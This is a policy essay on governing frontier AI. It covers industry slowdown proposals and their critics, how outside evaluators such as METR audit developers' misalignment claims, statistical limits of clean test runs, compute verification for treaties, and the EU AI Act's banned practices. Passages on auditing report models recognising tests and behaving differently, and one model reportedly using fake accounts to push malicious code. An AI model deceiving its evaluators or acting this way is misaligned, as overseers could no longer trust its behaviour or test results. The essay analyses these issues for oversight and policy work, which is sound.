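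His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work so that they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and he asked governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit how fast they improve their models. They need government help because an agreement between rivals to slow down may break competition law. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

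In November Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned part of this into an outline for American legislation. It includes a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is a red line in all but name, and he wants it in binding law. The disagreement with Türk is therefore smaller than it looks:

| What Türk asked for | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Red lines agreed between states | Partly. He wants a legal speed limit on self-improvement, starting in the United States |
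| Independent verification | Yes, by outside evaluators inside each company |
| Closer cooperation on security within the industry | Yes, and he adds common limits on the pace of progress |
| Compulsory reporting of serious incidents | Largely. The evaluators would report incidents, and the law would require every frontier company to admit them |
| Government checks on what models can do | Largely. The law would require risk assessments, tests and audits |
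| Mandatory human rights due diligence | Absent from his three steps and five principles |
| Alignment between the United States and China | Yes, but the United States should keep its export controls |
| Urgent action through multilateral bodies | No stated role for the UN in the steps. Governments would coordinate directly |

Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might then build it first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever stopped believing that. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz largely shares Amodei's concern about the risks, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he is frustrated that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and doesn't really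 argue for it.

Speed is the best reason to begin with companies. A treaty takes years, while Anthropic could admit evaluators within weeks. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a full day to greet another tree. A voluntary start also lets people discover what works before lawyers write it into a treaty. If evaluators found that they needed to see a model during training, for example, companies could change the arrangement without seeking approval from a hundred parliaments.

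The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI said they agreed with the September proposal, Global Issues reports. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the fears overblown, according to Roytburg. Slower development could reduce demand for his chips, though this doesn't make him wrong. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had already signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down but left open whether anyone should use them. But Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

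On 2 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" and a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. He thereby accepted that the subject needs international discussion and outside expertise. He went further in September by supporting Amodei's plan, which includes third-party evaluation and cooperation between governments. Most countries would still need an invitation to join a US-led forum.

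### The replies to Amodei and Altman

Türk wrote in his open letter that no company should decide "by itself which risks the world must accept", according to Global Issues. Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments. Amodei accepts much of this, since he wants a law too. Türk's complaint applies more strongly to the White House accord, which companies can leave without penalty unless the government makes it binding.

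In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he also points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leader. If the leader is six months ahead and every company halves its speed, the nearest rival needs a year to reach the leader's current position. Amodei may be completely sincere, and a slowdown may still be good for everyone, but this potential advantage is a reason to let someone without a stake in the outcome decide how fast companies may develop AI.

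Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI, answered Altman within days in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They granted that a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise. Their main complaint was that Altman had not mentioned the UN, only days before governments met in Geneva for its first global dialogue on AI. They conceded that the UN is slow, but pointed out that every country has a seat there.

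One proposal is to create an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for tests and incident reports, and help governments that lack the staff to regulate. Its proponents argue that a coalition of willing countries could start it without waiting for the United States and China, which should not hold the process "hostage".

Chesterman and Hall are closer to Altman than their tone suggests. Their agency would not license every model and need not begin as a universal treaty body, and Altman's forum could also do most of its tasks. The dispute is mainly one of values, over whether people affected by a technology are entitled to a say in how others govern it. There is also a factual question about whether a body could be effective without the two main host states, since it could publish excellent standards that no frontier developer has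 to follow.

### Resilience instead of bans

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the debate focuses too much on the models. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations will set. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they conclude that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and "must become central".

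Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the reasoning more fully in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the text could be identical. Email filters and bank checks have more information, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Limiting powerful models to a few companies could also create a new weakness, because thousands of products might then rely on the same model, and an attacker who found one flaw could exploit them all.

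Kapoor and colleagues object to people who make delay a goal in itself. As examples of the harm this does, they mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI that gives legal advice. They do not argue against every red line, however. They want a broad set of defences and accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

Suppose, for illustration, that criminals with AI tools would successfully attack 100 hospitals a year. A ban that keeps the tools from 80% of the criminals would reduce this to 20, as would better backups and faster repairs that defeat 80% of attacks. If the two work independently, doing both would leave 4. A government that could afford only one might sensibly choose the backups, which also help after a fire or an employee's carelessness.

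If each success were the release of a deadly engineered virus, four a year would be appalling, and even one might kill millions. Resilience is a good strategy when society can absorb some failures and learn from them. It is much less reassuring for the rare disasters that worry supporters of red lines, although vaccines and early detection would still save lives. It also doesn't help much when the government causes the harm. Ordinary institutions did stop the Dutch welfare software in 2020, but Australia's took four years to stop Robodebt.

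Part of this disagreement is about checkable facts. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. Amodei reports that AI has been driving much faster progress since the summer. Both could be right if AI speeds up the many parts of research that have checkable answers while humans still choose the questions. But the tests used models that companies have since replaced. The faster AI takes over the rest of the work, the less time hospitals and ministries have to adapt, and the weaker the argument for relying on them to do so.

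### Rules that favour rich countries

A treaty could also entrench the countries that already lead in AI. If it required an audit costing $2 million for each new model, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on each audit, while a start-up in Nairobi with revenue of $4 million would spend 50%.

Song Haitao, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in Geneva in July 2026 that countries of the global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI, audit its security and set standards (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). He sees open-source AI as a way for them to adapt models to local needs. Limits on capability conflict with this approach. Once a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can remove its safeguards, so a strict limit on what a model can do might end the publication of powerful models. Companies in rich countries could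 still sell access to theirs.

Neither Song nor China's representative at the same meeting, Jia Guide, opposed red lines. According to Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026), Jia said that countries have a right to choose their own AI products and that nobody should force them to take sides. China also sells such products, so it has a commercial interest in that freedom.

India has come closer to opposing a limit on these grounds. It has never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets only five states keep nuclear weapons. In 2015 talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats asked that any controls not widen the technology gap between states. Its 2025 national AI guidelines include the principle "Innovation over restraint", though they concern domestic policy.

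Other developing countries want more regulation. Xinhua reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for it at the General Assembly just before Trump spoke. Chesterman and Hall add that many states will import rules designed elsewhere even without a treaty. A small country may end up with American terms of service or European product standards that it had no vote on.

Whether audits shut out small developers is a factual question, and the answer depends partly on the drafters, who could exempt small models and make rich states pay for testing. How much risk a poor country should accept for faster growth is a value judgment that its own government has a better claim to make than a foreign expert, though that claim is weaker if the risk crosses the country's borders.

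These objections hardly apply to bans on particular uses. A rule against mass surveillance would not stop a Kenyan company from building an AI tool that advises farmers on crops.

### New powers for governments

Enforcing a limit requires monitoring. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in a few hands and might endanger the gains of the Enlightenment. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, warned the same year that global control of AI could threaten liberty more than the technology itself does.

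The usual answer is that inspectors would need to visit only the few data centres that can train a frontier model, not monitor personal computers. That is true for now, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If the requirement halved every year, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need 1,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to monitor many more sites or let the limit lapse. Howard's fear is therefore more plausible for a permanent limit than for one meant to last a few years.

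Governments could also abuse vague limits, for example by applying a ban on "mass manipulation" by AI to the opposition's campaign videos. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, first proposed by Russia, that raised a similar concern. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, warned that it would make states help each other collect electronic evidence for offences that some governments define to include peaceful dissent. Türk's own office had criticised the drafts for similar reasons.

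Supporters of red lines can answer that several of their limits restrict governments, as a ban on social scoring would, and that a few companies with unchecked power over AI also threaten liberty. But states tend to exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, and a treaty that needs the military's consent will probably contain a similar exemption. Someone who cares mainly about civil liberties could therefore support a ban on social scoring but oppose a limit on what models can do, unless that limit also bound intelligence agencies and let a court review each inspection.

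## How independent verification would work and what it can show

Türk's call for independent verification could apply to developers' claims about their models or to an agreement between states. Outside evaluators have started checking claims at a few companies. Nobody can check whether states are complying with a limit until they agree on one, but researchers have worked out much of how inspectors might do it.

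### How an auditor checks a developer

An auditor needs a claim that evidence could disprove, and "our model is safe" is too vague for that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more useful because it splits the case for safety into narrower claims. Many concern misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have concealed strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm. An auditor can look for evidence against either claim. Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. An outsider could refute that by identifying a danger the company missed, but could hardly confirm it.

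What the auditor can find depends on access. Each row of this table adds to the one above it:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | How the product responds to users, including users who try to trick it | What it could do without safeguards, and any model the company uses only internally |
| The model without safeguards | What a thief, or a user who got round the safeguards, could make it do | How the company trained it |
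| Internal records | Training methods, past test results, incidents, and how the company divides its computing power | Anything that nobody wrote down or that the company withheld |
| Staff | Doubts, ignored warnings, and what the records mean | What employees do not know or are afraid to mention |

Suppose a public model refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a pathogen. The auditor has learned how well the refusals work, but not whether the hundredth answer would help a terrorist. The auditor can find that out by testing the model without safeguards. If the model cannot provide dangerous information even then, the refusals hardly matter.

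*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. The paper recommends level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

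Today's audits work best on companies that want an honest answer. METR, a Californian nonprofit that has done many of the best-known reviews, admitted after its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025 that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them. The people who drew up the four levels also have some stake in the idea, since three of them work for METR and Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes such audits.

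The proposed audits would cover misuse by criminals, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. In each area, auditors would compare the company's claims with the facts, and its practices with its own policies, the law and common industry practice. The findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which can happen quickly. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR's reviews of the report came out in October and November, after METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

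Auditing has long had the problem that auditors can lose their independence when the companies they audit pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After both firms collapsed, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

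METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. According to its list of updates, it recently raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donations remove the temptation to please a paying client, but a charity can choose which companies to examine, and its donors can lose interest. If a law required every frontier developer to be audited, a levy on the developers would be steadier funding, provided that a regulator, not the company, picked the auditor.

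The contract determines who may publish the results. Until recently Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can no longer veto what the team publishes. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The obvious compromise is to publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, to a regulator.

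A bad result usually has no automatic consequence, so the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or carry on. The EU is a partial exception, because the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Elsewhere, Brundage and colleagues hope for pressure from insurers and government buyers. Such pressure might work much better on a company that wants a hospital contract than on one that uses its best model only in its own laboratory.

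### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor gives a model 3,000 tasks and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that comes to about 5%. With any higher rate, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.)

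Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times daily. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure. A computer can run that many short questions, but not that many tasks on which an AI agent works for hours and a human expert then judges the result.

A thousand failures would be a tolerable nuisance if they were rude emails, but a catastrophe if they were correct answers to people who want to make nerve gas. No feasible number of ordinary trials could show that this risk is small enough, so auditors need other evidence for such dangers, such as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge altogether.

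The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. If 2% of real requests are of a kind the auditor left out, and the model fails on a tenth of those, it would pass every test but still fail 2,000 times a day, twice the supposed maximum.

Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the possibility that this happens more often than the company believes. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disagree about what some recent results mean. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, either because Anthropic had trained them better or because they noticed that they were being tested. Running the same tests more often would not settle this. Logs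 of real use and reports of real incidents are better evidence, which is one reason to have auditors inside a company after it releases a model.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outside reviewers can achieve with unusually good access to a willing company. Its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), compared the full and shortened drafts of Anthropic's report and found the cuts justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

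In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers of the company's own summary could not have found this error. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

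The October review dealt with misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. The older terms let Anthropic veto or redact their text, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during its review. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

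The headline "independent reviewers agree that the risk is low" would accurately describe that review but would still be misleading. If the models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, the finding will stop being reassuring as they improve.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or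 its unreleased models.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main public measurement, an index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

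The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed in general terms what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts that they were necessary to get a report at all. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version, which seems sensible because a congressional committee could then test METR's judgment without giving Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

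Anthropic also kept control of what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Nobody outside the company has verified this division, which matters for any promise to put safety first.

On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in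 the private version was just below two, and the company admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed.

It's hard to know how much METR's review contributed to that statement. It did at least tell the public that "less than two" had meant "about two".

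Critics doubt that any of this counts as independent. In September, before the autumn reviews came out, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a METR colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR has also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

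The ties probably have not corrupted METR's judgment, since its conclusions in October and November were unwelcome. Gyges' stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and can end METR's access at any time. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, adds that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Others cannot repeat METR's analysis when it uses data that only METR has seen.

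### How inspectors could check on states

A treaty that limited the size of training runs would need inspectors who know how many AI chips each state has, where they are and what they are used for. Each government would first declare its large data centres, the chips in them and the biggest training runs planned there. Inspectors would then compare these declarations with chip makers' sales records, electricity bills and satellite photographs. If a government declared 50,000 chips at a site that drew enough power for 100,000, it would have to explain the difference.

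Next comes the question of what the declared chips have been doing. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that 40% of this capacity goes into useful work:

- 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- A training run of 10²⁷ operations then takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.
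- In 30 days the same chips perform about 10²⁶ operations.

If the operator cannot account for 30 days, it could have trained a second model with a tenth of the computing power used for the first. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which this data centre can perform in about three days. Inspectors who visited once a year and read the logbook could miss dozens of such models.

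An operator could also cheat without leaving any days unaccounted for. Suppose it reports running its chips at 40% of capacity but actually runs them at 50%. Over the 289 days, the difference adds up to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times as many as in the 30 missing days. Inspectors therefore have to measure how hard the chips are working as well as how long they are switched on.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One layer is inside the chips, which could issue signed certificates of the work they have done. Two more use separate devices, such as taps that record the traffic between chips or sensors that measure the chips' electricity use. The remaining three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

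The network taps would allow spot checks. The operator hands over a record of the training run, and inspectors pick random pieces of it. They repeat those calculations on a computer they trust and check whether the results match the recorded traffic. If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 10% are false, 30 checks are enough. The statistics that make it hard to show that a model is safe help the inspectors here, because hiding a big training run means falsifying a big share of the records. The inspectors also don't need to take the model away, which should make the procedure easier for a company to accept.

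Some of this technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested any of it against a government determined to cheat. It also works only on chips that inspectors know about. Smugglers have already carried restricted American-designed chips into China, so sales records alone won't give a complete count of the chips there.

Insiders may be the best way to find a secret site. A large training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom could tell an inspector about it. A treaty could offer them a confidential way to report, a reward and asylum for their families. In some countries, they would still be taking a serious risk. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him.

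### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Weapons inspectors have faced several of these problems for decades. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without such weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. They are trying to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. But a large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% amounts to ten bombs' worth. This is partly why the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

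A worse weakness was that inspectors checked only the material a state had declared. In the 1980s, they missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran partly at a nuclear centre they visited regularly. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors similar access from the start.

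Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. None ever has, probably because the accuser would be embarrassed if it were wrong and might have to act if it were right. Inspections that depend on governments accusing each other may never happen, so it would be safer to let inspectors of AI choose some sites at random.

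Chemical inspectors can also protect trade secrets by setting their instruments to show only whether a sample contains a substance relevant to the treaty. The spot checks on training runs are based on the same idea.

Other parts of arms control are much harder to transfer:

| | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of chemicals | Chips and the work they do |
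| What cheating leaves behind | Particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall | Residues in equipment and soil | Computer logs, unless someone deletes them |
| Whether inspectors can confirm destruction | Largely | Yes, for declared stocks | No, because a copy may exist elsewhere |
| Whether the dangerous amount changes | Hardly | Hardly | It falls as training methods improve |

Copies may be the most serious problem. A state that destroys a tonne of nerve agent under supervision has a tonne less, but a developer that deletes a forbidden model may still have copies on a few hard drives. Inspectors can hope to prevent a model from being trained, or to detect the training while it is happening, but they can't verify that a model no longer exists. They could still look for signs that someone is running it on a large scale, since that takes many chips.

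AI chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Almost every large data centre has a lawful purpose, and the same machines could be used to train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, visit a small industry that governments have always regarded as dangerous. AI inspectors would have one advantage, though, because nearly all the most advanced chips come from a few factories, where inspectors could count the chips before anyone could hide them.

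### What human rights would add

Evaluators at frontier companies mostly test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. These risks threaten the right to life, but Türk's office also worries about discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions. Inspectors could verify every frontier model and data centre without noticing those harms.

Inspectors cannot detect mass surveillance by counting chips, for example, because it needs so little computing power. Suppose a city scans 100,000 faces a day and analysing each face takes 100 billion operations. One of the 100,000 chips in the data centre described above could do the day's total of 10¹⁶ operations in 25 seconds. Video takes more, but still a trivial amount for a frontier company. Social scoring can run on an office computer. To check a red line on these uses, inspectors would have to visit the police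 station or the welfare ministry and ask to see its contracts, databases and instructions to staff.

The overall failure rate from a model test can also be accurate but show very little about the groups whom human rights lawyers worry about. If 60 of the 3,000 clean trials were in a minority's language, the auditor could rule out an overall failure rate above about 0.1%, but for speakers of that language could rule out only rates above about 5% (three divided by 60). To give them the same assurance as everyone else, the auditor would need 3,000 trials in their language alone.

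The developer may not have the relevant evidence. A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot tell an auditor how many families a ministry wrongly accused with it, or how often officials overruled its advice. The auditor needs the ministry's own files, including results for each group, complaints and their outcomes. Impact assessments would help because the auditor could compare their predictions about who might be harmed with what later happened. The auditor should also talk to people affected by the system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview a company's staff, and the equivalent for a welfare system would be to interview claimants without an official in the room.

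The audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues could cover part of this, since their category of unintended behaviour includes harm to outsiders. Auditors would judge a company by its own policies, industry practice and the law, so an audit could leave out discrimination if none of these mentions it. Mandatory human rights due diligence, which Türk asked host states to introduce in September, would give auditors a standard to apply.

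Publishing verification results can also help people challenge decisions in court. A redacted summary may be enough to assure investors that a model is hard to steal, but the same redactions could leave someone who has lost her benefits without the evidence she needs to win her case.

Human rights law already provides for independent inspections. Under a protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, a panel of independent experts can visit any prison or police cell in more than 90 countries and interview detainees in private. These countries must also set up national bodies that make regular visits. This system would be a good model for checking how governments use AI, because local inspectors can return often and the international panel can check on them.

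It also has familiar weaknesses. The panel's reports stay confidential unless the state agrees to publish them or stops cooperating, and neither the United States nor China has joined. Australia has joined, but in 2023 the panel called off a visit there because officials in New South Wales had kept its members out of several places of detention and it could not compel them to grant access.

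## Whether bans on AI can be defined and enforced

The European Union already has binding red lines on AI. Article 5 of its AI Act lists practices that have been unlawful in all 27 member states since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act the first law in the world to draw such lines. A company that crosses one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

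Nearly every item on the EU's list limits how AI is used. Türk's remark about AI that is "too powerful" suggests a limit on how AI behaves, which is harder to draft.

### What the EU prohibits

| Prohibited practice | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary advertising, and manipulation that does little harm |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to similar effect | Persuasion that does little harm |
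| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Credit checks based on relevant financial records |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Tools that support an investigation already based on facts about a crime |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a recognition database | A search for pictures of one particular person |
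| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Customers, travellers and patients |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Estimating age |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and suspects |
| Since 2 December 2026: making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Images of adults who explicitly consented |

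Summaries of the EU AI Act often make its list of banned uses sound broader than it is. *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect* (Andrews) includes "biometrics used to determine a person's identity", which, read literally, would stop detectives from matching fingerprints after a burglary. Qualifying words narrow the actual bans. For example, a crime prediction tool that uses "solely" a personality profile is illegal, but one that also uses evidence placing the person at the scene may be legal.

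### Live facial recognition by police

This ban applies only when the police, or someone acting for them, identify people in real time, from a distance, in a place open to the public. It does not cover a supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters, though data protection law may still prohibit this.

The police may also scan a crowd to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to search for suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder and armed robbery. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and without one the ban is complete. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

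Suppose the 20 wanted people at the imaginary railway station include a kidnapped child and two murder suspects, and the other 17 owe fines. The police could get permission to search only for the child and the murder suspects. If false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the watchlist, there would be about 15 a day instead of 100. But the cameras would still measure all 100,000 faces, so the exceptions protect people from mistaken arrest much better than from surveillance.

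The words "real time" create another gap, because the Act doesn't say how long a delay must be to fall outside the ban. It counts short delays as real time, so the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute. Searching last week's recordings is clearly outside the ban but falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that Parliament has since updated.

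Hungary tested this boundary almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who commit petty offences, such as attending a banned march. Live scanning for such offences would be illegal because they are not on the list of serious crimes. But if officers took photographs and compared them with a database afterwards, the government could argue that the identification was not in real time. Civil liberties groups have argued that a quick enough comparison amounts to real-time identification.

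The large fines may not deter the police either, because each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined under the Act.

### Emotion recognition at work

An employer breaks this ban by using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voices or faces, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, guidance from Denmark's digital agency, counts joy, sorrow and embarrassment as emotions, but treats tiredness and pain as physical states. The distinctions matter in a call centre:

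| What the software does | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listens for anger in an employee's voice | Yes | It infers a worker's emotion from biometric data |
| Listens for anger in a customer's voice | No | The customer is not at work, but the company must disclose the system |
| Looks for anger in an employee's typed messages | No | The words in a message are not biometric data |
| Watches employees' faces for signs of burnout | Yes, in the Commission's view | The medical exception does not cover general monitoring |
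| Notices that an employee is falling asleep | No | Tiredness is not an emotion |

An employer who wants to know which employees are angry could buy software sold as a fatigue detector. Detecting anger and detecting fatigue might use the same microphone and much of the same analysis. An inspector could not rely on the product's label and would have to find out what the software infers.

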